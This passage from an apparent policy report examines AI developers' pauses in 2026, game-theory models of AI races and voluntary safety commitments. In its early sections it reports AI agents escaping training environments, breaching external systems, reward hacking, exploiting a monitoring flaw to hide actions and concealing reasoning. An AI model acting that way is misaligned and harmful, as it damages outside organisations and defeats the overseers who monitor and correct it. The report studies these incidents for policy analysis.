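|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Reward hacking | Mythos Preview training | Three days of work discarded | Training resumed from an earlier point | None cited |
| Anthropic, April | Faulty training environments | Changes to those environments | About a month | Staff rebuilt the system and rechecked repaired environments | None cited |
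| Anthropic, spring | Mythos Preview's hacking ability | General release | Under three months | Fable 5 came out with safeguards on 9 June | None cited |
| Anthropic, June | Suspected way round safeguards | All access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Under three weeks | Government lifted its order | Export-control directive |
| OpenAI, summer | Hugging Face breach | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Work resumed under stricter controls | None cited |
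| OpenAI, summer | Breach and Astra's cyber ability | Largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Run restarted under new security requirements | None cited |
| OpenAI, August | Astra's cyber ability | Parts of Astra's development and release | About four weeks from the announcement | Release with limits on cyber functions | None cited; company's own framework |
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Over by 31 August | Partners had to adopt new precautions | None cited |
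| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Most resumed by 31 August, some did not | None cited |
| OpenAI, September | Research model reached the internet | Training of the most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed on 1 October | None cited |
| OpenAI, September | Unauthorised behaviour | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Seven weeks from the announcement to a successor | GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November | None cited |
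| Meta, disclosed in September | Safety and security work | Release of a Muse model | Several months | Unclear | None cited |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, by its own account | Pretraining of the next model and general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for pretraining | Pretraining planned for January 2027 | None cited |

Meta's row rests on Zuckerberg's word.

### Releases and oversights in the same weeks

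The companies kept releasing models throughout. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it disclosed its pauses. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI was about to release Astra when safety experts warned that its new design could make the reasoning of future agents harder to monitor. On 22 September, two days into its second pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 the same day. These launches don't contradict the pauses, because a company can sell a finished model while it holds back the training of the next, but customers would have noticed little interruption.

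The developers also missed a lot. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it reviewed past evaluations, and it later admitted that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". After reviewing what its agents had done, OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that OpenAI's agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

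Anthropic also dropped a precaution it had taken with earlier models. The Financial Times reported that it did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations got access. TNW, which had not independently verified the story, noted in *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that Anthropic had given no explanation. According to tbreak's summary, Anthropic's launch announcement did say that only a set of US organisations could use the model for now, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute still collaborated closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

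Pressure from Washington is at least as plausible an explanation as a wish by Anthropic to avoid an examiner that had embarrassed it a month earlier. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, covered reports that the White House wanted American testing first, and that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a second model. Whatever the reason, the institute lost early access to the model and could not insist on it. A legal duty to submit models would have changed that, unless the American government had forbidden Anthropic to comply.

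### Before harm or after it?

Developers sometimes acted before anyone outside the company was hurt. Anthropic's work in February and April, the slowdown of Astra and the decision on GPT-6.1 are examples. The suspensions of training in August and September came after agents had escaped.

Neither company ignored a danger it fully understood. In early July, OpenAI treated the problem in its systems as a security fault to repair and did not see what it implied about the agents. Its monitoring had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. Anthropic's large security effort in the spring left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and its three incidents happened there. For most evaluations, Anthropic had reviewed only a sample of the transcripts, after the fact.

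A law requiring developers to stop when they found a serious danger might have added little restraint in early July, because neither company had recognised one. Requiring them to monitor every test of a model with hacking abilities would probably have added more, since both companies widened their monitoring only afterwards. This assumes that a legislature would have thought of the precaution before the companies did, which is far from certain.

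The private incentives described earlier should be weakest during training and internal use, yet several of the largest pauses of 2026 affected those stages. This is probably because the failures became widely known after the agents damaged OpenAI's own systems and then a well-known company's. Anthropic's rollback in February shows that a developer can also act on an internal fault that nobody outside has noticed, though it gave up only three days of work.

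### What the restraint cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the breach probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, not counting the training that did not happen. The new monitoring also adds a continuing overhead of roughly 20% to the computing it covers, although the figure varies a lot between tasks.

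Evidence that either company lost its position is harder to find. Astra came out within days of Fable 5.1, and OpenAI launched two more models during its September pause. Any damage from lost training time would show up in later models. The two companies were also cautious at about the same time, so neither had much chance to pull ahead. OpenAI could not have counted on Anthropic being cautious too. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the sort of behaviour that might require one. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks.

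Amodei described Anthropic's later delays as costly. Investors seem not to have minded. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that the company's shares were up 8% around the time of the announcement. A single day's price is weak evidence, particularly for a company that had gone public less than two weeks before, but it fits the view that markets can tolerate caution, at least for six weeks. No developer in 2026 visibly kept holding back while a rival overtook it, which would be a much harder test of self-interest.

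### Did it outlast the alarm?

The pauses were short. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and little more than three weeks later a research model got onto the internet, so the August safeguards had evidently left a gap. But the company responded to a limited escape in September with a broad stop, whereas in early July it had patched the problem and carried on. It also meant to keep the stricter isolation of training systems and the extra monitoring after the pauses ended.

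We can't tell from 2026 whether such habits survive a quiet year, because the alarm never died down. In November, Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), they described models that hid their reasoning and got around safety limits, and some employees feared that management would put commercial interests first. OpenAI replied that its stricter requirements might slow releases, and Anthropic said it would slow development when necessary, even at a loss. Staff at both companies were discussing whether to keep the strongest models internal or stop training new ones, but Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) stressed that neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week before.

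Mythos comes closest to being a case of a developer growing less cautious, since Anthropic refused a general release and then made one less than three months later. But the public version had safeguards against hacking that had not been ready earlier. If those safeguards work, which the Commerce Department doubted, Anthropic waited until it had solved the problem.

### Self-interest or the shadow of regulation?

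Most of the large pauses happened while governments were threatening to act. After the June order, every developer knew that the US government could take a new model off the market by sending a letter. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July, and by September the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several of the companies. OpenAI confirmed the delay of GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump. Anthropic's November delay followed an election that brought in committee chairs who had promised to investigate the industry. Amodei announced the delay in an essay that also called for legislation.

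The timing of OpenAI's two training pauses does not settle whether it was responding to danger or to the prospect of legislation. Both pauses followed its own incidents rather than events in Congress, which suggests that it was reacting to danger. But a break-in also worries customers, insurers and legislators, so a developer that feared only for its servers and one that feared only Congress would both have stopped training after the Hugging Face breach. The timing of the GPT-6.1 announcement also proves little, because the Wall Street Journal broke the story and OpenAI may not have chosen the day.

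Anthropic's rollback, its April freeze and its decision to withhold Mythos Preview are better evidence of self-interest than later restraint, because they came before the June order and the Lieu bill. The first two also improved the product, since customers do not want a model that has learned to cheat. Withholding Mythos Preview is the strongest case because it meant giving up sales. Yet even then, Anthropic had reason to expect the government to react if it sold a powerful hacking tool to the public.

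Anyone who uses developers' conduct in 2026 as the baseline for judging a law may overestimate or underestimate how much they hold back on their own. Suppose a developer delays a model by four weeks, two for its own reasons and two because it fears what Congress might do. An observer who attributes all four weeks to self-interest will conclude that a rule requiring a four-week delay would add nothing. If Congress agrees and drops the idea, the delay shrinks to two weeks. The public record may also understate voluntary restraint, because a company under investigation may keep quiet about a pause it chose on its own rather than admit to a danger.

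Outsiders don't have the dated internal schedules that could separate these motives. When OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra, Axios noted that the release timing had already been unclear. So nobody outside the company can say how many weeks the slowdown added, or how many of those weeks OpenAI would have accepted if no law had been expected.

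## When does competition defeat a developer's caution?

A developer that would rather wait may release early because it expects a rival to do so. The delay calculation for a single developer left this out because it assumed the rival never responded. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can model both sides' responses. Competition defeats caution almost every time in some of its models, while in others two selfish rivals both hold back without any rule. The outcome depends on a few assumptions about what each side stands to lose.

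### More rivals and more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

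Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. If *n* teams compete and none knows any team's capability, including its own, each picks a safety level *s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if that exceeds 1. Greater enmity *e* and more rivals both lower safety. Extra rivals do so because a team that seldom wins is seldom hurt by its own recklessness, while cutting a corner still improves its chances of winning as much as it would with fewer rivals.

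Their formulas give these chances of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Knowing rivals' capabilities increases the danger because a team that knows it is barely ahead has to cut corners to stay ahead. Extra rivals do not always increase it. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters far more to winning than cutting corners does, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals.

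In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities depends on how much luck decides the race. In the older model, the side with the best score always wins. In theirs, the weaker side sometimes wins, and a race is more decisive when a small lead brings victory more reliably. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a little corner-cutting greatly improves a side's chance of winning. Open knowledge of capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. Otherwise it is safer, because a side that learns it is far behind stops taking risks to win.

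They illustrated this with the Cold War, an example that fits the model but doesn't test it. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of missiles it did not have, the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles, when it had 40 itself.

A law that makes developers publish what their AI systems can do might therefore speed up a close race. But knowing how capable a rival is differs from knowing whether it has stopped to do safety work, which no team in these race models learns before making its own choice.

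### When losing control is worse than losing the race

Both models give a disaster a value of 0, so it is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) drops that restriction. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work.

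The players are two states. Each decides once whether to race or to pause, and five quantities determine what follows:

- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage, and is 0 when the two are level.
- The winner's advantage *W* runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a player that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − *W*.
- The cost of lost control *C* is how bad a catastrophe is, on the scale where a safe win is worth 1. It falls on both players and can exceed 1.
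- The uncertainty σ is how far luck decides the winner.
- The safety level *s* is 1 for a player that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so a racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. But somebody always wins in their formula, so σ represents luck in who wins, and it is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. The 15% is also a judgment. Roussel and colleagues point to surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers gave outcomes as bad as human extinction at least a 10% chance, but those surveys did not ask about such a race.

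Player *i*, facing player *j*, expects

payoff = P(*i* wins) × [*sᵢ* − (1 − *sᵢ*)*C*] + P(*i* loses) × [*sⱼ*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *sⱼ*)*C*]

The winner's safety level determines the danger to both players. Each player's chance of winning depends on the capability gap and on who is racing. A player that races while the other pauses gives up 0.15 of safety and gains the equivalent of an extra 0.15 of lead. A player with a total lead of *g* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*g*/σ)).

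A player pauses when the danger it would create by racing outweighs the extra chance of winning. Write *L* for its chance of losing if both make the same choice, and *B* for (1 − *s*)/σ, the boost from racing. If its rival pauses, it pauses too when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1

If its rival races, it pauses only when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *L* − 1

The leader has a smaller *L* than the laggard, so the two conditions produce four thresholds, two for each player.

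### Two equal rivals

Suppose the players are level, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 82%, a gain of 0.318. But each win now carries a 15% risk of forfeiting the prize and suffering *C*, an expected loss of 0.82 × 0.15 × (1 + *C*). The gain equals this loss at *C* = 1.59. If *C* is lower, each side races even if the other pauses.

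The other threshold is 8.86. Between 1.59 and 8.86, each side pauses only if the other does. Above 8.86, each pauses whatever the other does, because it would rather take an 18% chance of winning safely than make a reckless victory more likely. The payoffs at three values of *C* are:

| *C* | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Its best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
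| 1 | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.060 | 0.275 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.327 | −0.185 | −0.025 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.500 | −0.531 | −1.044 | −1.075 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At *C* = 1 the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing, but when both race, each gets 0.275 instead of the 0.500 it would get if both paused. At *C* = 3 each player does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both pausing and both racing are stable outcomes. Roussel and colleagues call this a trust game.

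Pausing is easier when luck matters more. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16, because cutting corners gives a smaller advantage.

### A leader and a laggard

If one side has a lead of 0.2 and *C* is 3, the leader wins 88% of the time when both sides make the same choice. It will pause even against a racer, because its lead is larger than the 0.15 that the laggard gains by cutting corners. The leader's threshold for pausing against a racer is only 1.35.

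The laggard has a 12% chance of winning if it pauses and 38% if it races. When the leader pauses, the laggard races for any *C* below 3.56. So at *C* = 3 the leader pauses, the laggard races, and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. Above 3.56 the laggard pauses too, and neither company needs to trust the other to hold back. Equal rivals would reach that point only at 8.86.

Hostility also affects whether the laggard pauses. With *W* at 0.7, its threshold falls from 3.56 to 2.19, so it would pause at *C* = 3. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of risky technology races between states, similarly found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, a laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

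### When the players are companies

A state that loses control of a superintelligence may lose its people, while a company's shareholders can lose only their shares, so the judgment-proof problem also arises between rival companies. If a catastrophe would make those shares worthless, and the payoff scale sets worthless at 0, then *C* is 0 for shareholders in purely financial terms, and 1 − *W* is what the company is still worth after coming second. With the same σ and the same 15% risk, two equal companies that cared only about money would pause together only if coming second preserved at least 61% of the value of winning. Each would pause whatever the other did only if coming second preserved about 90%.

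Companies find restraint easier than that for two reasons. Their executives and staff fear more than financial loss, which raises *C*. And in an ordinary market the runner-up keeps some customers, so *W* is probably well below 1. When OpenAI and Anthropic released rival flagship models within days of each other in September 2026, neither drove the other out of business. But *W* could rise sharply if the leader's models began to build their successors and its lead started to compound.

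Companies in one country also answer to a government that can fine them or order them to stop. Rival great powers have no such authority above them, so the penalties discussed below are more realistic for companies than for states.

### What a rule would add

Roussel and colleagues asked when a moratorium serves a state's own interest. They did not measure what a law would add, but their model implies an answer, which varies by case. The table is an inference from their model, with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1 throughout.

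| Case | Example | What happens without a rule | What a rule adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pauses whatever the other does | Level, *C* = 10 | Both pause | Nothing |
| Each pauses only if the other does | Level, *C* = 3 | Both pause or both race | Assurance |
| The leader pauses and the laggard races | Lead of 0.2, *C* = 3 | The laggard races | Coverage of the laggard |
| Each races whatever the other does | Level, *C* = 1 | Both race | A penalty that makes racing unprofitable |

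If each of two companies will pause only if the other does, even perfect knowledge of their preferences isn't enough to predict whether they would pause without the rule. Both might pause, or neither might, depending on what each expects the other to do. The rule therefore adds either all of the restraint or none of it.

Partial assurance can be enough. At *C* = 3, a developer does better by pausing if it thinks there is at least a 48% chance that its rival will pause. That threshold is 79% at *C* = 2 and 20% at *C* = 5. A law with patchy inspections could therefore stop a race between developers that are afraid of the outcome, but fail to stop one between developers that are only slightly worried.

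When only the laggard races, neither a duty that binds only the leader nor a voluntary pledge that the laggard declines to sign would add any restraint. An expected penalty of just over 0.03 of the value of a safe win would stop the laggard. The leader would welcome that penalty, because its expected payoff would rise from 0.45 to 0.88. A leading company that lobbies for a rule may therefore be sincere about safety and still profit from the rule.

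The leader could also pay the laggard to hold back. *The IAEA Solution* analysed a pact between states in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. In the example here, promising the laggard about 4% of the prize if it holds back and the leader wins would have the same effect as the penalty. But *The IAEA Solution* found that when the rewards of coming first are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals falls within certain ranges.

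### How large a penalty?

The hardest case for a regulator is two equal developers with *C* = 1, since each races whatever the other does. If the rival pauses, a developer expects 0.572 of the value of a safe win from racing and 0.500 from pausing, so an expected penalty above 0.072 is enough to keep both pausing. If the rival races, the developer expects 0.275 from racing and 0.060 from pausing, so the expected penalty must exceed 0.215 to make pausing the better choice.

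A penalty between the two figures turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust game. Two developers that had paused would stay paused, but two that were racing would keep racing and pay the fines. In that range, the law still needs a way to get both to stop at the same time.

Deterrence depends on the expected penalty, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If inspectors catch one violation in four, the fine has to be 29% of the prize to keep two pausing developers from resuming, and 86% to stop a race already in progress.

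If a safe win is worth $100 billion to a company, keeping the pair from defecting takes an expected penalty of $7.2 billion. The ordinary fine in the AI Kill Switch Act, at most $2 million a day, would take almost ten years to reach that amount, and the $20 million a day for defying an emergency order would take about one year. A fine also works only if the company can pay it and the winner of the race still obeys the courts. An order to stop training, backed by control over the computers, may therefore work where a fine would not.

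### If pausing alone doesn't make anyone safer

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, presents a similar model. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can substitute for human thinking on most tasks of economic or military relevance. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability *x*, less than a half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* when AGI arrives.

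Accelerating against a country that keeps to the baseline pace raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. So each country accelerates whatever the other does if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and otherwise each accelerates only if it expects the other to. The slower player in the example of two equal rivals wins 18% of the time. With that value for *x*, the shared cost has to exceed about a third of the gap between first and second prize before cooperation becomes stable.

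In Abraham and colleagues' model, a country never pauses if its rival accelerates. Both countries suffer the full harm when AGI arrives if either has accelerated, even if the careful one wins, so a country that pauses alone reduces its chance of winning and gets nothing in return. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner's safety level alone determines whether a catastrophe happens, so a player that pauses has some chance of winning safely and averting it.

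The break-in at Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, gives some support to RAND's assumption that a reckless developer can do harm without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues studied an intermediate version, in which the loser's precautions also affect the danger, and found that both sides take less care because each benefits less from its own precautions. If a reckless developer can do damage even when it loses, cases in which developers pause regardless of each other are rarer than the thresholds above suggest.

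The two papers agree that a race can be a problem of trust, and *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes the race between states for superintelligence that way. If that description is right, information about what rivals are doing can be as useful as punishment.

### More than one round

In practice, developers decide repeatedly whether to speed up, and they can react to one another. The RAND model has a repeated version in which AGI may arrive in any round. Both countries begin at the baseline pace, and if either accelerates, both accelerate permanently from the next round, so a country that accelerates first has an advantage for only one round.

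Suppose the shared cost *c* is a tenth of *A* − *B*, and ignore any income earned along the way. In a single round both countries would accelerate, because the gain of 0.32 exceeds the cost of 0.1. In the repeated version they can keep to the baseline pace as long as the chance of AGI arriving in any one round is below about 31%. A round is in effect the time a rival takes to notice and respond. Secrecy lengthens rounds, which makes cheating more attractive, and inspection shortens them.

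This bargain holds only while the last round seems far off. If everyone knows which round is last, nothing deters cheating in that round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and by the same logic cooperation fails from the first round. Abraham and colleagues found that cooperation is easier to sustain when keeping to the baseline pace earns more each year than breaking away. But for a company that sells each new model, breaking away probably earns more.

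### Other assumptions that matter

Extending the formula of Roussel and colleagues from two equal players to five raises the threshold for pausing from 1.59 to 3.14 if everyone else pauses, and from 8.86 to 14.8 if everyone else races. One of five developers has only a one-in-five chance of winning if all are careful, so it has less to lose by taking risks. This agrees with what Armstrong and colleagues found when nobody knows anyone's capability.

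The model also assumes that the players share one estimate of *C*. Suppose instead that one of two equal developers puts it at 1 and the other at 5. The optimist races whatever the other does. The worried developer would have joined a mutual pause, but it races too, since its estimate is below 8.86. One optimist is therefore enough to set off a race that the other developer would have avoided. Better assurance does not help, because the optimist really is racing. Only a penalty, or evidence that changes the optimist's mind, would stop the race.

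A pause would leave some risk, although the model assumes it leaves none. If a careful developer still ran a 5% risk, the thresholds for two equal players would move from 1.59 and 8.86 to about 2.0 and 6.3. The higher threshold falls because the two choices differ less, so racing gives less of a boost. The word "pause" is also misleading, because in the formula two players who pause still build superintelligence, slowly and safely, and one of them still wins. That describes a delay for safety work better than a lasting ban, which would give neither side the prize.

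The model's most important assumption is that each developer can choose only between a full pause and a 15% risk. At *C* = 3, neither of two equal developers wants to break a mutual pause by taking a 15% risk. But if one of them could take a 2% risk, its expected payoff would rise from 0.500 to 0.506, and the other would respond in kind. If both can choose any level of risk, with each point of safety still reducing capability by a point, they end up at a 20% risk each, which is worse than the race in the original model. For equal developers the trust game then disappears, and full safety holds only when *C* is at least 4. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the trust game comes partly from limiting each side to two choices. They defend the limit as closer to how governments decide, but this is less convincing for a company that can trim a few days from its testing.

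A promise to be careful leaves each developer free to reduce its precautions slightly, and so does a law that asks only for "reasonable" precautions. A rule that specified which tests to run, and for how long, would make small reductions visible. Repeated interaction between developers can also provide some restraint, if rivals notice small reductions and respond to them.

### Which case are frontier developers in?

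Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI developers had signed a petition on pacing frontier development. The petition says that "intense competitive pressure" keeps any single company from slowing down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

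The petition is as consistent with a trust game as with the classic prisoner's dilemma Axios described. In both games, every company prefers a joint slowdown to a race, but only in a trust game would a company keep its word once its rivals had slowed down. Companies' statements can't show which game they are in, because a developer that intends to break a joint pause also has reason to call for one. At *C* = 1, a developer that races does about twice as well if its rival pauses (0.572 instead of 0.275).

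Developers' actions in 2026 are better evidence. On the public record, none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made its pauses or delays conditional on a rival doing the same. Each company therefore seems willing to delay for a few weeks after a visible failure whatever the others do, and a rule that required only that would add little. Zuckerberg's argument is right about such delays.

OpenAI and Anthropic would not necessarily hold back for six months or a year. A short delay gives up little of a lead and may prevent another embarrassing accident, but a long one could decide who wins. Nobody has tried a long delay, and the employees' petition suggests that the people closest to the work do not expect their own companies to try it alone. For long delays, the two companies are probably in either a trust game, where each would hold back only if the other did, or a prisoner's dilemma. The trust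 game is somewhat more likely, because their leaders and staff talk about losing control as far worse than coming second, and because the companies watch each other closely and compete again with every new model. This is a judgment about what people at the companies believe, and shareholders who fear only for their investment would push towards the dilemma.

OpenAI and Anthropic also face competition from other developers. Zuckerberg rejects an industry-wide slowdown, and Axios reported that some in American companies and government fear a slowdown would give the lead to China, whose openly available models are catching up. If OpenAI and Anthropic paused together for long, a company behind them might see its best chance to catch up. A rule that bound only these two would therefore assure each that the other would hold back, but not that the developer most likely to race would.

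Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pretraining run by six weeks, until January 2027, is a small test of how competitors respond to caution. If OpenAI uses the time to pull ahead, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma, and if it also slows down without any agreement, that would suggest a trust game. Six weeks may be too short to show either.

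## Can developers bind themselves or one another without a law?

If two developers would each wait as long as the other did, their problem is trust, and they might solve it without a regulator. They could make public promises, let inspectors in or sign a contract to slow down together. Such an arrangement can replace a rule only if it still changes what a developer does when waiting puts it at a disadvantage, and if rivals can see that the arrangement has this effect.

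### Promises a company makes to itself

In a safety framework, a developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and the safeguards it will need before releasing, or sometimes before training, a model with those abilities. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and other leading developers followed. These frameworks can influence decisions. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August 2026 because the model seemed likely to reach the "Critical" level in the company's own framework.

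But a company can change a framework it wrote itself. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of risk by the time it built a model at the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic released a third-level model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. By then its policy gave general thresholds for the fourth level, but not the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised. Anthropic called the 2023 version outdated. It did not mention the dropped promise in its main list of revisions, but did in a marked-up copy linked from the same page.

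Some frameworks take rivals' actions into account. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has let the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the danger had really changed, to announce the adjustment and to remain more protective than the rival. A reasonable argument for such a clause is that one company's caution prevents less harm once an equally dangerous model is on sale. But the clause also lets the least careful developer weaken the others' commitments.

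In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait without falling behind, so the old pledge mattered most when a rival was close, and the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. A developer can also lose its lead. According to Tech Trenches' newsletter post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that withholding Mythos had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months.

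A promise can deter a company from racing if the company would lose enough by breaking it. In the earlier example of two equal developers that are both tempted to race, a penalty of about 7% of the value of winning would sustain a joint pause, whether it came as a fine or as lost customers or staff. But withdrawing the pledge does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with investors. Nine months later it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

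Even so, Anthropic held back repeatedly in the months after it dropped the pledge, so its restraint in 2026 came mostly from something else.

### How well did companies keep their earlier promises?

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. A company gets a point for each indicator that the company's public documents show it had met by the end of 2024.

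The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so they may be too low. A company has good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights, and some of the commitments don't suit companies that mostly don't build models. But even a perfect score would not show that the promise had changed what a company did. Wang and colleagues recommended that signatories publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments had made a difference.

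At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below a stated threshold. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve frameworks that followed against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified the capability level at which the company would pause development, so outsiders could hardly tell whether a company had broken the central promise.

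Developers' voluntary promises may outlast a binding rule that a president can revoke alone, though a statute is harder to repeal. President Biden's 2023 executive order placed mandatory requirements on developers, but President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, according to PPC Land. The voluntary commitments of 2023 stayed in place.

### One company follows another

Employees tried to get a joint slowdown started with their petition, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Their signatures do not bind their employers, but Amodei took up the phrase in his essay of 12 September 2026. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, without halting training. He proposed three steps:

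1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this step lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down.

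Other developers responded within hours. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* quoted Altman as promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms, while Elon Musk of xAI said he agreed with Amodei. These responses are better evidence for a race to the top than Amodei's stories about recruits, because everyone could see who moved first and who followed. However, admitting evaluators is a small sacrifice. They take up desks and staff time and may embarrass the company, but they don't give its rivals a month's lead.

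In November Anthropic took some more demanding steps on its own. It postponed its next pretraining run, moved staff to safety work, and began to require that its most sensitive models run only on tightly restricted computing clusters, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). It is also trialing a 14-day wait before using a new model to develop later ones. The wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, and safety and security research may go ahead during it.

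These steps are much smaller than what Amodei thinks is needed. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks. He also wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days where Anthropic now waits 14. If the law Anthropic proposed covered the same models, it would add 46 to 76 days to the company's own wait. Anthropic may lengthen its trial, but for now the difference fairly indicates how much restraint it favours but will not undertake alone.

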